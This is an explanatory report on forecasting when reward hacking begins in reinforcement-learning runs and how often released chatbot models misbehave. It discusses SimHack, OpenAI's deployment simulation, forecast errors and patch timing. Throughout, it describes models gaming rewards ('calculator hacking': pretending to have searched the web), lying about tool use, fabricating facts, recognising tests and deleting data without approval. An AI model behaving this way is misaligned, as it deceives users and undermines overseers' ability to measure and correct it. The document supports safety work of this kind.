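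### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs of 33 recipes on programming problems, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of one recipe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model and compared each forecast with ten real runs.

The table gives the error in the median onset as a percentage of the real value. For comparison, Deng and colleagues also used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of the other five.

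| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, different from the reference runs | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, same as the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Exploit-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Exploit-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
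| 64 attempts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack's average error was less than half that of the five real runs. It also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 (1 is a perfect ranking). This is impressive for a rule fitted to a model less than a sixth of the size, but it also partly reflects noise in the real runs. They vary enough that a median of five is a noisy estimate, while SimHack can average out its own noise over 100 simulations.

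The zeros in the first row probably make both methods look more accurate than they are. If a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. With that row's lower learning rate, the exploit may not have taken over in time in the real or simulated runs. Excluding that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

A team about to start one run should expect a larger error than either figure, because both concern the median over several runs. It may also care more about an early onset than a typical one. Deng and colleagues therefore tested forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, using a score that penalises forecasts more if they are too late than if they are too early. SimHack's average loss on this test was 7.9%, only slightly better than the 8.3% for five real runs, and it did much worse for the recipe with 32 attempts per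 prompt.

SimHack also takes less compute when a team has many recipes to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49, so SimHack saves GPU time when a team compares three or more recipes. That calculation leaves out the initial sampling, which is also substantial. It took about a million attempts, while an average run of the larger model generates roughly 50,000, but a team only has to do it once for each starting model.

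### Using the forecast to delay an exploit

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the prompts. They designed several orders by hand to delay the exploit's onset, picked four based on the simulations and tested them in real training. On average, the onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders. The model's rate of correct solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

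The comparison doesn't show how much of that delay came from the simulator. The researchers had already designed the candidates to delay onset, and the ordinary orders included one that put exploit-prone prompts first and one that put easy prompts first. A fairer test would have included some of the hand-designed orders that SimHack rejected. Still, the simulated and real onsets of the eight orders had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the simulator's predictions were useful for distinguishing better orders from worse ones.

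A later onset gives the team more useful training before they have to stop the run or patch the reward, but it doesn't remove the exploit.

### What the forecast needs

SimHack can forecast only exploits that the team already knows about and can detect. If the detector doesn't recognise an exploit, attempts that use it count as "other", and the update rule can't make successful "other" attempts become more common. The simulated run would then look safe even as the model learned the exploit in the real run.

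Even a detector designed for a known type of exploit can miss cases. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested automatic detectors, mainly on games and simulated robots. The detectors found about 82% of the cases that experts had identified. If a detector like that raised no false alarms, the measured rate would reach 50% only when the real rate was about 61%, so the recorded onset would be too late.

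The target recipe must also draw its prompts from the same pool as the reference runs, because each prompt has its own fitted numbers and the simulator has none for a new task. In a new environment, a small model must first learn the exploit, or the reference runs contain nothing to fit. A company that adds environments faster than it can review them would constantly need new reference runs.

Deng and colleagues tested two models that are small by current standards, on programming problems that a model answers in one go. On Thaman's longer tasks, models used exploits more often as honest work became harder. Deng and colleagues' experiments don't show whether a rule fitted to a small model would still work for a model hundreds of times larger on tasks with many steps.

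## Forecasting misbehaviour rates before release, and the cost of forecast errors

An exploit that survives training is released with the model. Developers therefore want to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, and they can check the forecast after release. OpenAI has made and checked such forecasts for several ChatGPT models and published the errors, which give teams some idea of how much to trust a forecast when deciding what to patch.

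### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It replays real conversations but lets the unreleased model write the next reply:

1. The team draws a random sample of users' messages from ChatGPT traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
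4. The team fixes the instructions for an AI grader, which checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

Models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Replays largely avoid this problem. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

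The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20. This was after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes couldn't influence the forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison data, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

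### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests use adversarial prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine categories of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the adversarial prompts did so in 7.

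Three of the six wrong predictions from the adversarial prompts concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no violations from either model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. When smaller changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

The forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

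This naive forecast was surprisingly hard to beat. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better, and they scored each forecast by

score = −[K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real replies checked and K the number flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so the result gave no support to the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

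A few categories largely decided this result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained there, because GPT-5.2's rate was much closer to the actual rate of fabrication. An error of a given factor worsens the score more in a common category, so being wrong by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts did more damage than being wrong by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking.

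Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation was closer than the naive forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But nobody knows in advance which categories these will be. Selecting them afterwards also puts the naive forecast at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by at least that factor in all of them.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for the naive forecast too. The simulation is more useful than this suggests because it can predict a change, which the naive forecast never does. Still, a team that relied on the simulation for every category would have gained no accuracy overall over the naive forecast.

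### The calculator-hacking miss

Calculator hacking is a reward exploit in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. In GPT-5.2 it occurred in 11.0 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, so a team relying on it would have thought the exploit was almost gone. The actual rate was 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's.

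The same method had been much better at discovering the exploit. When Williams and colleagues simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using conversations with GPT-5, they found calculator hacking in their audit, although GPT-5 didn't do it. The test was retrospective, but it suggests that replaying old conversations can reveal a new exploit. It also shows that a method can find an exploit and still forecast its rate poorly.

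### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users' conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed its own conversations with the same model. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

observed / forecast = (observed / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / forecast)

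The first ratio measures the error from the environment, because the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The second measures the error from using old conversations. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the forecast too high and the other too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. The exploit depends on a browser tool, so a small difference in how the tool worked could plausibly have suppressed it.

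Another experiment suggests that the conversations are not the cause. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with newer models. GPT-5.1 used the calculator exploit about as often in these old conversations as it had in real use.

An unfaithful environment is a form of model mismatch, like a simulated tank on the brine line with the wrong gain. An engineer can detect the mismatch by feeding the recorded valve positions to the model and comparing its output with the sensor readings. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations is the same kind of check. Outdated conversations are more like a change in the incoming water. Even a perfect model of the tank would be calculating the response to yesterday's water, so improving the model won't help.

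Using old conversations makes the forecasts less accurate. Across three models, forecasts from the public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in the six categories closest to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and works in several steps. Such work is rare in the public conversations, most of which are short.

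Even a few months' difference in the age of the sampled conversations may matter. Williams and colleagues found that in a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent ones might have been better.

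### Making the environment more realistic

A realistic test environment is especially hard to build for coding agents, because their actions can change files and online services. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to online services.

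An AI judge then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. With everything available, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports 42% for a later model, so the simulation was somewhat easier to recognise. The simulation still forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of employees' use of the model showed an increase of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from a near-final version of the same model, which makes the forecast easier than one based only on its predecessor.

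### Using the last measurement to correct the forecast

Because a Smith predictor adds a predicted change to the latest measurement, any constant offset in its model cancels. The equivalent for misbehaviour rates, where errors are usually ratios, is

corrected forecast = old model's observed rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

For example, if the simulation detects only half of all harassment, it does so for both models, so the factor of one half cancels. This is why OpenAI compares one simulation with another in its forecasts for GPT-5.6.

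Williams and colleagues published rates for the nine categories of harmful content, which allow a test of this correction on three releases, or 27 forecasts. The median error is a factor of about 1.4 with the correction, 1.55 without it and 1.5 for the naive forecast. The correction improves 13 forecasts, worsens 12 and leaves two practically unchanged, which isn't enough to show that it works in general.

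The correction helps when the simulation has a steady bias. The simulated rates of harassment were too low for all three releases, and the correction reduces the errors from factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 to 1.6, 1.1 and 1.2. It works poorly for rare misbehaviour, where a few cases can change the ratio a lot. For GPT-5.2, the simulated rate of self-harm content fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, while the real rate barely changed. The correction makes that forecast worse because it applies the false drop to the measured rate.

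The correction also requires both simulated rates to come from the same simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for that model and warned of "sometimes significant biases". By the time OpenAI prepared the next system card, it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the observed rates. An engineer who replaces the model in a Smith predictor has the same problem, because the predictor's memory still holds the old model's outputs. The engineer can fix this by running the stored inputs through the new model. For OpenAI, that would mean replaying the old conversations with the new simulation.

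OpenAI tested the revised simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as lying about work. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the earlier simulation also showed almost none before the exploit's rate tripled.

A team that patches exploits can't use any of these errors as a stability margin, because the margins calculated earlier concern the predicted effect of control actions, and Williams and colleagues didn't forecast the effect of individual patches.

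### Rare failures and new abilities

A simulation can't measure failures that don't appear in its sample. OpenAI says the rarest failures its experiments could measure occur in about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind, which they take as evidence that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and the main evidence for that is its retrospective discovery of calculator hacking. The graders for misaligned behaviour also use the model's written reasoning, so a model would be harder to assess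 if that reasoning stopped showing its intentions.

New abilities cause a different problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve. If a model can suddenly operate a user's computer, people will ask it for things that appear in no earlier conversation, and they may trust it with longer tasks. The main experiments simulated only one reply, so they couldn't show how users and the model adapt to each other over a conversation. However, the researchers found no clear benefit from simulating more turns in early tests.

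OpenAI still recommends red-teaming for rare and severe failures. Like the searches for exploits before training, red-teaming doesn't show how often a failure will happen, so a team can't simply add the results to the forecast rates.

### Why errors compound when an exploit grows

A released model's misbehaviour rate may vary around a fairly steady level, but during training an exploit can keep becoming more frequent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit the way a task is specified. A team that patches during training therefore needs to forecast growth, and an error in the estimated growth rate compounds over the forecast period.

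Suppose the rate of an exploit grows by a fraction g per step, but the team assumes growth of h. After n steps,

forecast / true rate = ((1 + h) / (1 + g))ⁿ

With true growth of 30% per step and assumed growth of 20%, this ratio is 0.92 after one step, 0.62 after six and 0.38 after twelve. The forecast is therefore 38% too low after six steps and 62% too low after twelve. These growth rates are illustrative, and real growth would have to slow eventually because the misbehaviour rate can't exceed 100%.

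If the first measurement of the exploit is 10% too low, every later forecast will also be 10% too low, because the error grows in proportion to the exploit, as it does in any open-loop unstable process. An error in the growth rate makes the relative error larger at every step.

The timing forecast is also wrong. If the exploit starts at 1% and keeps growing by 30% each step, it passes 50%, the level that defines hacking onset, at step 15, but the team expects this at step 22. SimHack's onset forecasts depend on its fitted numbers in the same way.

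Forecast error also affects how much a patch achieves. Suppose a report shows a rate of 1%, and a patch takes n steps to prepare. When the patch takes effect, it lowers the rate by exactly the number of percentage points the team forecast for that moment.

| Steps until the patch takes effect | True rate | Forecast, and size of patch | Rate left after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30% | 1.20% | 0.10% |
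| 3 | 2.20% | 1.73% | 0.47% |
| 4 | 2.86% | 2.07% | 0.78% |
| 5 | 3.71% | 2.49% | 1.22% |
| 6 | 4.83% | 2.99% | 1.84% |
| 12 | 23.30% | 8.92% | 14.38% |

Every row has the same error in the assumed growth rate. With a delay of four steps or less, the exploit is rarer after the patch than it was in the report, and the rate keeps falling if the team measures again and repeats the process. When the delay is five steps or more, each patch leaves a higher rate than the one before it, even if the team patches regularly.

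The calculation applies only to patches that work by degrees, because a patch that closes an exploit completely doesn't have to match its rate.

### Acting on an uncertain forecast

The best-supported rule is to compare every forecast with a naive baseline, such as the previous model's rate. This takes almost no effort, and OpenAI's own registered test shows that a sophisticated simulation may not beat the baseline overall. The comparison also shows which forecasts need checking. Of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecast and the baseline differed most for calculator hacking. The forecast was 6.5 times lower than GPT-5.2's rate, which alone would have justified a closer look at the simulated browser.

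But a disagreement doesn't show which number is wrong. The simulation's rate for lying about tools also differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of three, and in that case the simulation was right. Before acting on a disagreement, a team could replay the current model's own conversations and check whether the simulation reproduces that model's known rate.

Some evidence also supports starting each forecast from the newest measurement. Recent ChatGPT conversations gave better forecasts than the old public ones, although the two collections differ in more than age. Nobody in these studies tested the rule on a growing exploit, where the case for it comes from control theory and arithmetic. In the example above, if a team makes one forecast and never updates it, the forecast is 62% too low after twelve steps. If the team receives a three-step-old report at every step and starts each forecast from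 the latest one, its forecast of the present is never more than 21% too low.

New reports also let the team correct the growth rate, but only if they cover enough attempts. If the rate rises from 1.0% to 1.3%, samples of 1,000 attempts from before and after the rise will contain about 10 and 13 exploits, a difference that could easily be chance. Samples of 10,000 will contain about 100 and 130, and the difference is then about twice its standard error. A team that reviews fewer attempts should combine several reports before it changes its estimate.

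Control engineers would also advise acting on only part of a forecast, as the team in the earlier patching example did by removing half of the believed error in each round. The data on released models support this only weakly. Taking the geometric mean of the simulated rate and GPT-5.2's rate reduces the calculator-hacking error from a factor of 21 to a factor of 8, but the typical error over all 20 categories hardly changes, from a factor of 1.75 to 1.74.

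Acting on only part of the forecast can fail to stop a growing exploit. In the example with a delay of three steps, the team has to remove at least 70% of the forecast rate to stop the exploit from growing between reports, and with a delay of four steps it has to remove about 90%. Acting on half the forecast would fail in both cases. Partial action therefore suits exploits with a fairly steady rate, or cases where an excessive patch would seriously harm honest work. If the exploit is growing fast, pausing the run may be safer than a small patch based on an uncertain forecast.

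Shortening the delay avoids this dilemma, because it reduces the error from a wrong growth rate without a better estimate of that rate. At a delay of one step, removing a quarter of the forecast rate would hold the exploit steady. The deployment studies don't compare short and long delays, so the case for shortening the delay rests on the arithmetic and on experience with control loops. A team can shorten the delay by reviewing samples more often or by preparing patches for known exploits in advance, and it can measure the benefit by recording the correction delay for each exploit.
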